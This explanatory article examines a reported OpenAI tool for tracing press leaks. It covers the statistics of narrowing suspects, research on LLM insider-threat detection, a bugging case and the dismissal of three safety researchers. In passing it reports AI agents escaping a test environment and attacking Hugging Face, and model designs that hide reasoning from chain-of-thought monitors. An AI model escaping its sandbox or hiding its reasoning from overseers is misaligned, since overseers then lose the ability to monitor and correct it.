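A private Slack channel's member list shows who can read it. The Oversight API can return everyone in a channel or direct message, including people who have since left, with the dates they joined and left. Former members matter because the source may have left the channel before the investigation began. However, Slack keeps only the most recent dates. An employee who belonged to the Denmark channel all winter, left in March and rejoined in April will appear to have first joined in April. If the article came out in March, a tool that relied on that date would wrongly rule this person out.

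Slack's access log is patchier. Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API* explains that each entry records who did something, what they did, which file or channel it concerned and where it happened. Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions* lists events for viewing or downloading a file, joining a channel, and looking at a public channel without joining it. But there doesn't seem to be an event for a channel member reading a message. If the leaked fact was in a message rather than an attached file, the log probably doesn't show which members read it and which never opened the channel that week.

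Google keeps better records for documents. An administrator can see who viewed, edited or downloaded a file in Google Drive, and when. But Google's *Drive log events* notes that the log leaves out some events, such as someone printing a file from Google Docs, or the download when someone attaches a Drive file to a Gmail message. Google's apps also sometimes fetch a file in the background because a user has previewed another one nearby. The log labels these events separately, but an investigator who overlooked the label would count people who never saw the document.

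Both companies also record searches. Slack lets authorised administrators export members' searches from the previous 90 days, and Google logs Drive searches, including the words people typed. An employee who searched for "Heron children test" two days before the article would stand out, even if they were a product manager preparing for a meeting.

OpenAI's data agent may create another gap, because an employee could learn a fact from its answer without opening the original document. The agent answers from a stored copy, so Google's log might show no visit by that employee. OpenAI would need a record of what the agent retrieved for each person, and it hasn't said publicly whether it keeps one.

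### From 4,000 people to 12

In the invented company, the tool finds the delay in the launch calendar, which 400 people can open. The results with children are in a test report, which 150 people can open, and the Danish negotiations are in a memo, which 60 can open. The tool compares the three access lists and finds that 12 people are on all three.

The 12 people left out of 4,000 are on all three lists because access follows seniority and job, so the three facts did not point to them independently. If the company had handed out access at random, the expected number on all three lists would be 4,000 × (400/4,000) × (150/4,000) × (60/4,000), or about 0.2. The group probably includes a few executives and their assistants, a lawyer, someone in finance and an administrator who can open everything. Many of the same people would turn up after the next leak, whoever was responsible.

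Comparing the lists this way also assumes that one person supplied all three facts. Reporters often piece a story together from several people who each know only part of it. To allow for this, the investigator would have to consider everyone who could open *at least one* of the files. The short list would then grow to between 400 and 586 people, depending on how much the lists overlap.

The access logs can shorten either list. Suppose all three files are in Google Drive, and the logs show who opened each one before the article was published:

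| Fact in the article | File | Could open it | Opened it before publication |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Delay until the autumn | Launch calendar | 400 | 180 |
| Trouble understanding children | Test report | 150 | 55 |
| Negotiations in Denmark | Memo | 60 | 22 |
| All three | | 12 | 4 |

The logs narrow the 12 people to four. One of them opened all three files on the afternoon before publication, while the other three last opened them a month earlier. An investigator would start with that one, though the employee might have opened the files for a planning meeting that day.

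If the delay had been in a Slack message instead of a calendar file, there would probably be no log of who read it. The investigator could then check only the other two files. Perhaps six of the 12 opened both, so the list would shrink to six rather than four.

A ranking would be more forgiving than a strict cut-off. One simple method gives people points for each fact they could have known, with more points for facts that fewer people could see. If *N* people work at the company and *n* of them can open a file, the file could be worth log₂(*N*/*n*) points:

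- The launch calendar is worth log₂(4,000/400), or about 3.3 points.
- The test report is worth about 4.7.
- The memo is worth about 6.1.

Someone with access to all three files gets 14.1 points, and someone with access only to the report and the memo gets 10.8. It makes sense to keep the second person on the list, because they may have heard about the delay in conversation. The score measures how much of the story a person could have read in these files, not the probability that they spoke to a reporter.

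Nobody has reported whether OpenAI's tool ranks employees, and the security team could do that by hand. Either way, the most useful output would include the sentence from the article beside the matching passage, the date of that passage, and each person's access records. An investigator could then quickly see if the matching memo was about a different data centre, which would be very hard to tell from 12 names alone.

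## How far can the tool's suggestions be trusted?

In the invented company, the tool compared three access lists and found 12 people who had access to everything the newspaper printed. The investigator wants to know who talked to the reporter, but the lists don't show that. Plenty of people could have learned the same facts without being on any of the lists.

The data centre owner's managers, lawyers and bankers know about the negotiations in Denmark, though none of them work for the company. An investor may have heard about the delay while deciding whether to put in more money. An engineer who left in February will still remember how badly the assistant did with children. Inside the company, people who have read a memo tell people who haven't, and access logs don't record those conversations. If the reporter had several sources, it's quite possible that none of the 12 said anything.

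The Decoder wrote that the tool "suggests" possible sources, and that verb seems about right. How far those suggestions can be trusted depends on how often the real source is not among them.

### What a place on the list is worth

Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 70% chance that the source is one of the 12. That figure is a guess about how much information spreads by other routes. It can't be calculated from the access lists, and another investigator might say 30%. If nothing distinguishes the 12 from one another, each has a 0.70/12 chance of being the source, or about 5.8%. That is much higher than 1 in 4,000 (0.025%), but each is still about 94% likely to be innocent.

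The investigator then looks for a second signal, such as a record of contact with someone at the newspaper. Suppose it flags 80% of people who leak and 5% of people who don't. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged person is the source:

P(source | flag) = P(flag | source) × P(source) / [P(flag | source) × P(source) + P(flag | innocent) × P(innocent)]

For one of the 12, this comes to

(0.80 × 0.058) / (0.80 × 0.058 + 0.05 × 0.942) ≈ 0.50

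So an employee with access to all three files and a link to the newspaper has only a 50% chance of being the leaker, even though that evidence sounds damning. The 50% is an average over how many people the signal might flag. If it flags exactly one of the 12, that person's chance is about 68%, and if it flags two, each has a chance of about 41%.

If the security team skips the access lists and checks all 4,000 employees, one of whom is the leaker, the signal will flag about 200 innocent people (3,999 × 0.05). A flagged person's chance of being the source is then 0.80/(0.80 + 200), or about 0.4%. The signal is as accurate as before, but the base rate of leakers is much lower among all staff than among the 12.

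| Who the team checks | Share of innocent people the signal flags | Chance before the flag | Chance after it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 people, 70% likely to include the source | 5% | 5.8% | 50% |
| 12 people, 30% likely to include the source | 5% | 2.5% | 29% |
| 12 people, 70% likely to include the source | 30% | 5.8% | 14% |
| All 4,000 staff, one leaker | 5% | 0.025% | 0.4% |

The 14% case may be the most realistic, because several of the 12 are probably executives who talk to reporters as part of their job. A signal that rarely flags an ordinary engineer could flag these executives routinely. The 5% figure has to be accurate for innocent people *on this list*, and an investigator who measured it on the whole company would badly overrate the evidence.

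### When the same name keeps coming up

More leaks by the same person should narrow the list of suspects. If each story's facts reach a random 5% of the 4,000 staff, about 4,000 × 0.05² = 10 innocent people will have seen the facts in two stories, and 4,000 × 0.05³ = 0.5 will have seen those in all three. After three leaks, the list would usually contain the leaker and at most one other employee.

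But access isn't random. Suppose 100 of the 4,000 are executives, assistants and administrators who can each see 80% of what leaks, while everyone else can see about 3%. On average, about 200 people can still see the material behind each story, but about 68 will now match two stories and about 51 will match three. Further leaks clear ordinary employees quickly and well-connected ones very slowly. Someone who can see 80% of the company's secrets will match three leaks in a row about half the time without having leaked anything, so a third match is hardly evidence against them.

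The problem is worse when the stories come from different leakers. If three employees leak one story each, probably none of them is on all three lists. Even with random access, there is about a 40% chance that some innocent person matches all three, and with realistic access there will be dozens. An investigator who assumes a single leaker will narrow the list to people who had nothing to do with any of the stories, and will mistake this for progress.

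### Can language models spot an insider?

The 80% and 5% are invented, and nobody seems to have published error rates for a tool that traces press leaks. The closest research tests how well language models find employees who steal data or sabotage systems, usually in simulated companies.

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 381 normal logs and four that contained a threat. The model caught all four threats but raised 39 false alarms, so about nine in ten of its alarms were wrong. In a control run on 385 logs with no threats, it raised 45 false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a much higher false alarm rate. Both models are now old, and a test with only four threats gives little evidence of how many a model would miss.

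*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulated 51 days at a company and had ten models search its records for culprits. Of those records, 96.4% were harmless. The models also read records from before anyone had done anything wrong. In that period, the best flagged one of 48 innocent employees, while the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 39. At the best models' rate, a search at a company of 4,000 would flag about 83 innocent employees before any wrongdoing had occurred.

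In Flynt's most useful result for leak investigations, a malicious colleague tricked an employee called Chris over the phone and then got into Chris's account. All ten models detected the trick, but eight still classed Chris as suspicious or as a likely threat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned "suspicious" even after noting that Chris's other logins that day came from a known device on the company's network. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared Chris. An access log identifies an account but not the person using it, so a leak-tracing tool could make the same mistake after someone steals a password or borrows a laptop. However, Flynt tested only one simulated company with three wrongdoers, and newer models may clear Chris easily.

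Headline accuracy figures can mislead here. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) had one model score short stretches of employees' activity for risk and a second model decide which stretches were malicious. On the insider data, their best version caught 94.47% of the malicious stretches, and 48.55% of its flags were correct. Flagging everything would have been right 46% of the time, because malicious stretches made up 46% of the sample. The published figures imply that the system flagged about 86% of the harmless stretches. If it were used as a second signal, a flag would raise the probability for one of the 12 from 5.8% to about 6.4%. Alghamdi and colleagues warn that an even smaller share of flags would be correct on ordinary activity. They used two fairly small open models, so a company like OpenAI could surely do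 better, but it's hard to say by how much.

A detector can also react to who someone is. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) studied detectors that learn what normal workdays look like and give a high score to any day they predict badly. Part of the score came from the worker's profile, which included their place in the organisation and simulated personality traits. When Angdembay counted only what people did, the chance that a day of misuse scored higher than a normal day for the same person rose from 68% to 85%. The trained detector also predicted identical actions less well when they were paired with another worker's profile. Angdembay wrote that "an alert is not evidence of misconduct." A new recruit or someone in an unusual job, for example, might look suspicious for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

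The high catch rates in this research probably don't apply to press leaks. These systems look for behaviour such as copying files in bulk at night, but an employee who tells a reporter about a memo they read for work may have done nothing unusual on a computer. False alarms are probably still a problem, since innocent people sometimes behave unusually whatever the investigator is looking for. One advantage of the reported procedure is that it starts with a leaked fact, so there are fewer people it could wrongly flag.

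### Identifying a source from their words

If the article quotes its source, the security team could try to match the quotation to someone's Slack messages. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's tool does this, but models have become good at related tasks.

Besides the matching experiment with embeddings, Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent edited profiles of 338 Hacker News users and let it search the web for their names. It correctly identified 226 (67%), got 25 wrong and mostly declined to answer for the rest. They also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct but couldn't fully verify them.

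The interviews are the closer comparison, because the scientists had spoken on the understanding that readers wouldn't learn their names. But they had talked at length about their past research, which gave the agent a lot to search for. A news story is mostly in the reporter's words, and the source may contribute one quoted sentence or none. The amount of material matters a great deal. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and tried to rejoin them. With 90% of the proposed matches correct, they found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

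The true author may also be missing from the pool. *Authorship attribution*, as *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) defines it, means finding the most likely author in a set of candidates. A system built only to do this will name one of the 12 even when the source is a banker in Copenhagen. Lermen and colleagues let theirs abstain, and worked out how often its answers would be correct:

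precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR]

Here π is the chance that the right person is in the pool, like the investigator's 70%. When they are, TPR is how often the system names them, and FMR is how often it names someone else. FPIR is how often it names anyone when the right person is absent.

They estimated that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, the system could find at least 9% of those matches at 90% precision. If that is right, its answers can be reliable even when matches are rare, as long as it gives no answer for nearly all profiles. But a million such profiles would contain 100 real matches, of which it would find nine, so 90% precision would allow only one wrong answer in the whole million. The test included about 5,000 profiles without a match, far too few to measure an error rate that low.

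When a newspaper prints an internal email word for word, the writing style can't help identify who leaked it. The style can only help identify who wrote the email, which the company already knows.

### When the tool misreads a document

The arithmetic about the 12 assumes that the tool found the right files. Suppose it matches the newspaper's sentence about the delay to a planning note that says the launch "would slip to autumn if the tests go badly". The note describes only a possibility, and the people who could read it didn't necessarily know about the later decision. If the tool still treats the note as a match, the later steps will identify the wrong people, however precise they are.

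Giving a model real documents reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search documents in several steps, cites hallucination rates of up to 33% in legal research tools that answered from retrieved texts. One cause it lists is passages that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer, which is what went wrong with the planning note. The survey also warns that a false statement made early on can become the basis for later searches, which then reinforce the error.

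Another model could check the answers, but it's hard to know how well this works. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a method that rewrites unsupported claims, and used three models to judge the results. The measured share of answers with hallucinations fell by 28 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 21 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma. All three judged the same answers, so much of the apparent improvement depended on the judge.

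The legal figure is too pessimistic for this task, because checking whether a passage states a particular fact is much easier than answering a legal question, and OpenAI can use better models than those products had. A misread document is also the easiest of the tool's errors to catch. The investigator just has to open the file and read the sentence, though they might not do so.

### What investigators do with a name

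People tend to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it, which researchers call *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they already viewed AI favourably. Both conditions could easily apply to a security team at an AI company, where disproving a lead might take days of interviews.

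The evidence is mixed, though. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and had them judge matters they had no stake in. When experts did something close to their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. A professional investigator might therefore do better than the experiments suggest.

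Police officers are also professional investigators, and their use of facial recognition is less reassuring. The software compares a photograph with a large database and returns similar faces, much as the tool reportedly returns people with access. Many departments forbid officers to arrest someone on a match alone. A Washington Post investigation, cited in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025), found that 15 departments in 12 states had done so anyway. Some officers described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". In six of eight wrongful arrests, police had failed to check alibis, and in five they had failed to collect key evidence.

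The same mistake was still happening in 2026. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers in Florida treating candidate matches as grounds for arrest. In Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective over an arrest for cheque fraud that allegedly rested on a match alone. His complaint says the department's own policy allowed matches only as leads. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) reports that a federal judge let the case proceed in November, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing. The ruling concerns police rather than private employers, but the history shows that a "leads only" rule needs enforcement.

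CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That figure doesn't show how often investigators go wrong, because there is no good count of the searches that led to a correct arrest or to nothing.

### Checks that would help

The most important check is evidence that doesn't come from the access records. If the tool lists someone because they could open three files, finding that they did open them is only partly new information, because people with access open files all the time. A message from that person to the reporter would be much stronger evidence. The evidence should also be something an innocent person on the same list would be unlikely to have, which rules out much of what looks suspicious at first.

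*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research in which people relied less on an AI system's advice if they had to decide before seeing it. An investigator could write down who they suspect, and why, before opening the tool's list. The review also notes that explanations can worsen over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. This is a reason to show the investigator the matching passage rather than a fluent paragraph about why an employee seems disaffected.

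An investigator who already suspects someone can reword the question until that person appears, and then keep only the last result. A record of every search, including the failed ones and the names that dropped out, would guard against this. The security team could also run the tool on stories that certainly had no leaker, such as coverage of an official announcement, and count how many employees it connects to them. The 45 alarms in Claude Sonnet 3.7's control run are a reason to do this.

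Finally, the person should get to reply before the company decides anything. They may know that a colleague was using their account, or that the Danish negotiations were common knowledge in another team. Their reply may not clear them, though. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Osorio after he showed that he wasn't at the bank, but an employee accused of talking to a reporter can rarely prove that the conversation never took place. So the burden of proof has to stay with the company.

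### Are leads worth having if most are wrong?

A defender of the tool could accept nearly all of this and still want to use it. Investigators have always worked from leads that mostly come to nothing. In Detroit, where police may use a facial recognition match only as a lead, one of the nine searches in a year produced a lead, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. A list of 12 people with a 70% chance of including the source is much better than a list of 4,000, even though at least 11 of the 12 are innocent. The alternative may also be worse, since a manager without the tool might suspect whoever complained most recently.

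The arithmetic in this argument is right, but whether it justifies using the tool depends on what happens to the people on the list. If an investigator spends an hour comparing dates and then drops 11 names without telling anyone, the wrong leads do very little harm. If the company reads the private messages of everyone on the list or suspends their access, it does that to 11 innocent people when the leaker is on the list. The other 30% of the time, it does it to 12 and finds nobody. A 5.8% chance that someone is the leaker might justify a quick look at a log, but even a 50% chance would not justify a dismissal.

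The company can also use the result without suspecting anyone. If the tool traces the Danish story to a memo that 60 people could open, the company can send the next memo like it to only 15 of them. That makes sense even if none of the 60 is guilty, and if the tool picked the wrong memo, the worst outcome is that 45 people have to ask for a document they used to receive.

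## Has OpenAI's AI led to anyone being caught or fired?

There is no public evidence that the tool has identified anyone who leaked to the press. OpenAI hasn't announced such a case, and no former employee seems to have blamed the tool for their dismissal.

We can't infer much from this silence about whether the tool works. A company that fires someone for leaking has little to gain from explaining how it found them, and the person may never learn how. OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaking in April 2024, but their cases don't settle the question either, because that was nearly two years before anyone reported that the tool existed.

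Two cases from October 2026 come closer. In one, OpenAI said its models had helped it investigate a hidden recorder, but that case is about alleged bugging and didn't start with a news story. In the other, OpenAI fired three safety researchers a month after an unwelcome article in The Information, but there seems to be no public report that AI played a part.

### The recorder behind the television

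On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The charge became public four days later in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI fired him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026).

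The allegations come from a criminal complaint based on an FBI agent's sworn statement. No jury has tested them, and Alfozan is presumed innocent. His lawyer, William Pernik, told the BBC that the allegations "appear wholly out of character for him" and said the defence would investigate who was responsible.

Prosecutors say Alfozan spent several weeks learning where OpenAI's leaders met by asking an internal "productivity tool" about building addresses, meeting rooms and their calendars, and where executives and outside partners met. BBC News dated these questions from 17 August to 16 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a blog post summarising the complaint and early coverage. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, describes the tool as an AI agent and reports that he also asked which rooms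 could hold six or more people. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room where the recorder was found.

Then, from 24 to 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to ask for help with building a recorder, encrypting its memory card and listening to it remotely. The complaint doesn't charge her. On 27 and 28 September, the person using the account allegedly asked about the device that OpenAI would soon find, including its MAC address, which identifies an individual piece of network hardware.

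OpenAI believes the recorder was put in the room around 28 September. The room had no camera then, but cameras elsewhere in the offices showed Alfozan near it on ten days that month. On the 28th he was there from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m.

After the discovery OpenAI began working with the FBI, and by 5 October there was a camera in the room. That afternoon it recorded Alfozan looking behind the television. He also left a bag in a printer room that day. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second recording board like the first, which they removed. Alfozan collected the bag the next day and sent the company a list of things he said someone had stolen. The list, as Gioino quotes it, includes cash, sunglasses and a power bank but doesn't mention a recorder.

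### What did OpenAI's models contribute?

OpenAI's only claim about its models, made in a post on X, is that it used them to "understand the device and where it had come from". But Dellinger (2026), in *Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model*, thought that "pretty standard detective work" had identified the suspect.

"Where it had come from" could mean who made the recorder or who put it there. The recorder was a Seeed XIAO ESP32-S3 Sense, a thumb-sized board with a microphone, made by a company in Shenzhen. OpenAI called it "sophisticated", while Bloomberg identified it as a $14 hobbyist device. A model could certainly help identify the maker. An investigator could show it a photograph of the board and a copy of the software, and ask what the part was, what the program did and when it was compiled. The FBI's affidavit dates the software to 28 September, so investigators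 would have known which day's camera footage to watch first.

It's only a guess that OpenAI's models did any of this. The published accounts of the complaint describe camera footage, a searched bag and records of what someone typed into two AI systems, but they don't describe a model linking the recorder to Alfozan.

AI's role in the case is much clearer as a tool the suspect allegedly used. According to the affidavit, Alfozan chose the room after questioning OpenAI's own agent. If so, the agent helped an employee work out where to listen to executives, even though he wasn't allowed into the room.

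The affidavit also quotes what Alfozan asked the agent, so OpenAI must keep a record of at least some of the questions employees ask its internal AI systems. In a leak investigation, such a record could show who learned a secret from an agent's answer without opening the document that contained it.

The complaint doesn't name the chatbot that helped with the recorder. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI could have found the account by searching its own records for the device's MAC address. This would have taken only an ordinary text search, but it would have meant searching customers' conversations, which go beyond the Slack messages and emails that the tool can reportedly read. There is no report that OpenAI did this. If the chatbot belonged to another company, investigators would presumably have had to ask that company for the records.

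Gioino asked OpenAI whether anything had alerted it to Alfozan's questions before it found the recorder, and hadn't received an answer when the article came out. The last of the dated questions came two weeks before the discovery, which according to Dellinger happened during a security sweep. The questions therefore seem to have drawn suspicion only after OpenAI found the recorder. That isn't much of a failure, because people in a large office often ask where meetings are, and an alert for every question about a room for six would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

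OpenAI hasn't said whether the models it used in the recorder case were the custom ChatGPT. The reported procedure for that tool starts with the text of a news story, and this case didn't involve one. A security team with a chatbot that could search internal records might well use it for both jobs, but success with the recorder would still be weak evidence that it can identify people who leak to the press. The investigators had a physical object, a room and a likely date, whereas after a leak they usually have only an article, whose source may have used only a telephone.

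### What do prosecutors still have to prove?

The evidence against Alfozan varies in strength. Being near the room on ten days means little on its own, since a colleague with a desk around the corner might appear on camera just as often. His presence there is more suspicious because he had no authority to use the room, but it doesn't show that he went in and planted anything.

The MAC address is much stronger evidence, because whoever typed it on 27 or 28 September had details of a recorder that OpenAI didn't find until the 30th. The evidence is weaker on who typed it. The account was linked to Alfozan's wife, and prosecutors connect it to him through identifiers and internet addresses that it shared with his own account, but two people in one household could easily share an internet connection. The second board is important because security staff found it beside Alfozan's own wallet and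 ID, so its link to him doesn't depend on who was typing.

No one has shown that the recorder captured a conversation. OpenAI copied the memory card but couldn't recover or decrypt any of the files. The company and the Justice Department called the contents encrypted, but Gioino noted that the affidavit says only that they "may have been". Alfozan could still be convicted without proof of a recording, because the charge covers "endeavoring" to use a device to intercept speech as well as using one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

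It is less clear whether Alfozan was spying. The original complaint didn't allege it, although officials spoke of national security from the first day. On 18 October prosecutors told the court that he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They also warned that "additional serious charges" might follow.

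Magistrate Judge Alex Tse decided the next day that Alfozan might flee and ordered him held without bail. Prosecutors alleged that his wife and infant son had left for Saudi Arabia that month on business-class tickets bought by a Saudi military official, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

In November, prosecutors further alleged that Alfozan was affiliated with the Saudi government, had uploaded files to Dropbox and had photographed confidential files, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. In October, OpenAI had said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Both statements could be true, because a company's confidential files include many other kinds of material.

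The new allegations became public about six weeks after the arrest. That timing is weak evidence that investigators found the uploads by searching the records of someone they already suspected, which is far easier than picking one person out of thousands.

*Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that Alfozan was free on bond by 25 November and that his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case. If the case goes to trial, the defence may get to question how investigators found him, and OpenAI might then have to explain what its models did. Employees who are quietly fired for talking to a reporter rarely get to question how they were found.

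### Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers?

The second case began with the kind of article the tool reportedly starts from. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model had raised security concerns. One concern was that the model might be harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text, called a *chain of thought*, for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. If a new design moves the reasoning out of the written text, researchers lose one of their best ways to check.

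On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety staff. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust essential to its work.

All three had worked closely on the company's most delicate safety problems:

- Tomek Korbak had investigated why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when OpenAI asked it to examine how the company's agents had come to attack Hugging Face.
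- Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.
- Mikita Balesni studied misaligned behaviour in models and also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He had earlier been a founding member of Apollo Research, another outside evaluator.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied wrongdoing and said that their dismissals had left former colleagues unsure what they were allowed to do. OpenAI replied the next day with an internal memo and a public statement. Bot Mutiny reported that the company accused the three of a "breach of trust".

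The most direct account comes from Korbak, who said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company's head of safety told him in a meeting that OpenAI no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

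Wang's case has no obvious connection to leaking. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In the letter, the three say she had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting and asked IT to end her access when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't. They say her email program mixed the two inboxes, and she clicked on a sensitive message by accident. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

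If that is right, the case shows how an access log can mislead. The log would record that Wang opened a confidential message meant for an executive, but probably not that she had asked IT to remove her access or that the message had looked like one of her own. OpenAI could check most of this quite easily, because the requests to IT and the warning to the executive should have left records.

Balesni was working with other AI companies on commitments to keep their models monitorable. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. By this account, he did send material outside OpenAI. The disagreement is over whether he had permission and whether he had removed enough sensitive detail.

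OpenAI gave much less detail. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies on handling information, but it didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. That conflicts with Korbak's account, though perhaps less than it seems to. A manager might object to how he passed on a particular document but not to METR receiving it. In that case, Korbak would reasonably remember being fired over METR, while OpenAI could cite a breach of its information policy.

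The word "pattern" is harder to reconcile with the letter, because one accidental click is not a pattern. Either OpenAI believes Wang did more than she has described, or it counted separate incidents involving three people as one pattern. It hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell which. Employers often avoid discussing individual dismissals in public, so the lack of detail doesn't show that OpenAI has a weak case. But the public has only a general accusation to compare with three fairly specific defences.

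*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three also believe OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety, which the company disputes. The best evidence for retaliation would be that other employees handled information the same way and kept their jobs. The letter suggests that others did handle it the same way when it says the three followed "the working norms of the time", but it gives no examples of colleagues whom OpenAI treated differently.

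### Did they leak to The Information?

The researchers deny being the source for the September article and wrote, "We do not know who it was." They argue that they had no motive, because the article damaged their effort to get AI companies to agree on limits to designs that nobody can monitor. They also deny telling the press about their dismissals.

A denial from people who have just lost their jobs isn't conclusive, but the point about motive has some force. Someone negotiating quietly with rival companies would have good reason to keep the subject out of the news. But someone worried about a new design could also have thought that publicity would help stop it. According to Forlini, OpenAI has publicly accused them of mishandling information, but not of being The Information's source.

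If OpenAI did put the article into the tool, Korbak and Balesni would very likely have appeared in the results, since they worked on the problem the article described. Korbak had looked for the cause of Astra's declining monitorability, so he presumably had access to many of the relevant documents. He would have appeared in the results whether or not he had spoken to a reporter.

A leak investigation can also uncover conduct unrelated to the leak. An investigator who reads the messages of people who knew about Astra may find an exchange with an outside evaluator, or an email that someone shouldn't have opened. The company might then fire the employee involved without learning who spoke to the press. The month between the article and the dismissals would leave time for this, but it would also fit an ordinary review of how staff handled information during the Hugging Face investigation, or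 a complaint from a colleague.

Neither the letter nor Forlini's article explains how OpenAI investigated the three researchers, and no public account seems to say that it used AI, let alone the tool. The researchers may not know how they were investigated. They complained of rumours that they had shared a memo written for the board, and said that OpenAI had never raised this with them. The rumours may have had nothing to do with their dismissals, but if the memo was part of the reason, they had no chance to answer the accusation.

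### When does talking to an evaluator become a leak?

A leak is a disclosure that the company did not authorise. Disclosures to reporters are fairly easy to classify, because hardly any employee has permission to give journalists internal documents. It's much harder to say whether a disclosure to METR is a leak, since OpenAI had asked METR to investigate.

METR couldn't examine the Hugging Face incident without confidential information, and Korbak's job was to help it get some. But permission to talk to an organisation rarely covers everything a person knows. Suppose an evaluator asks how an agent got out of its test environment, and the clearest explanation is in a Slack conversation that also mentions an unreleased product. The contact could copy the whole conversation, which would help the evaluator most but would also be the easiest choice to punish. They could instead write a summary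 that leaves the product out, or ask a lawyer first, which might take days while the investigators wait.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation was "without precedent" and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as the work went on. They said Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies in place at the time, which leaves room for an honest mistake. They also said frequent contact with the outside investigators was essential for building trust.

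OpenAI still has a reasonable argument for strict rules. Even a trustworthy evaluator may get hacked or employ someone who talks to a reporter. If each researcher decides alone what to share with outside organisations, even with good intentions, the company can't keep track of who has its secrets. A written approval process would also protect employees, who could point to the approval later.

The company being examined would control what its examiner learns. The most important facts in a safety investigation are often the ones managers would prefer to leave out, and a technical contact who is allowed to share only approved material can't do much to correct a misleading account. If the rules are also vague, the company can decide afterwards that a conversation went too far, so employees will tell evaluators as little as possible, even when the rules would have let them say more.

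Which side is right about these dismissals depends mostly on whether OpenAI had a written rule when the sharing took place and whether the researchers knew about it, and only a few people know those facts. Balesni says his managers knew what he was doing, so OpenAI should have messages that support or contradict him. The researchers presumably lost access to those messages when they lost their jobs, which makes it harder for them to prove that someone had approved their work.

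The dispute also shows a possible weakness in searching staff messages for leaks. Someone leaking to a reporter has good reason to stay off the company's systems, while a researcher who thinks that talking to METR is part of the job has no reason to hide it and will probably use a work account. A search for confidential material leaving the company would therefore find the researcher much more easily than the reporter's source, and someone with good judgement would have to tell an approved disclosure from a breach.

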